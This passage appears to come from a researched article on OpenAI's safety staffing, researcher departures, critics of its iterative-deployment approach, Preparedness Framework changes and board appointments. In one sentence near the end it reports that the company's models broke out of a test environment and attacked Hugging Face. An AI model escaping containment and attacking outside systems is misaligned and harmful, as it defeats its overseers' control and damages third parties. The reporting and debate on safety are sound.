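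Willison (2025) noted in *Reflections on OpenAI* that French-Owen had been at OpenAI for just over a year, during which the staff grew from 1,000 to 3,000, putting him in "the top 30% by tenure". His account is therefore decent evidence of how many people worked on safety in 2024 and 2025, but it tells us little about whether things had got worse since the board crisis.

French-Owen's "large number" is consistent with Kokotajlo's much smaller count of AGI safety staff in Fortune, because Kokotajlo didn't include Weng's far larger team. That team mostly dealt with the kind of risk French-Owen called practical, so OpenAI could have expanded it without replacing any of the Superalignment researchers.

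An OpenAI researcher who works on existential risk made a similar point in an online discussion of French-Owen's account. The researcher said that the company published most of its research on such risks, but that "there just isn't that much" of it because people get more credit for improving products. The researcher also reported never meeting resistance to publishing, but someone else who had worked at OpenAI replied that they had met it on several projects. Brundage's complaint about publishing limits may therefore have been common but not universal.

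Altman has more or less confirmed the difference in outlook. In 2026 he explained why so many safety researchers had left by telling The New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. The remark is vague, but it suggests that OpenAI's focus on practical risks was partly a choice and not just a result of losing staff.

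The critics mostly object to OpenAI's method, so more staff wouldn't satisfy them. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom French-Owen mentioned by name, argued that OpenAI expects very capable AI to remain a "mere tool" if the company designs it that way. He thought competition made this almost impossible. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns AI could cause human extinction, criticizes OpenAI's preference for "learning from iterative deployment". It argues that if extinction is a real possibility, a company should work out how to avoid it before building the system. Robinson's essay is close to this view. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for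 Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

Trial and error works well against harms like hate speech, where a company can see the failure, fix it and try again, but badly against harms that leave no second chance. French-Owen lists biological weapons as a practical risk, yet one successful use could be catastrophic, so his two categories don't neatly separate the harms a company can learn from. OpenAI's experience with the long-running model partly supports both sides. The company learned things from using the model that its tests had failed to show, which also means that passing those tests had not shown the model was safe.

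### Who gets listened to

Influence is the hardest of these to measure from outside. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Madry was the only person in a safety job at OpenAI with any real power. If so, the company's safety staff had lost much of their influence by July 2024, before any of the four left. Another former employee said they could never tell what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it.

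OpenAI originally put five staff members on its Safety and Security Committee: the head of security, the chief scientist and three people who led safety teams. By April 2025, only the first two still had the same or similar jobs. That month OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. Adler was "overall happy" to see the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because it had dropped a promise to test versions of its models trained to be better at risky tasks such as bioengineering. The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, a description the company called unfair.

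In August 2026, however, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached the level the company defines as critical. Somebody's safety assessment evidently still mattered, nearly two years after the four researchers left and weeks after the changes to Preparedness. OpenAI hasn't said who decided to slow the work. The slowdown also came soon after the company's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which would have made almost any management more cautious.

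The OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, has since appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board and praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. Campbell had worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return knew too little about safety, so she might well approve of the appointment. But there is no evidence that the Foundation chose him because of anything she or the other departing researchers said.
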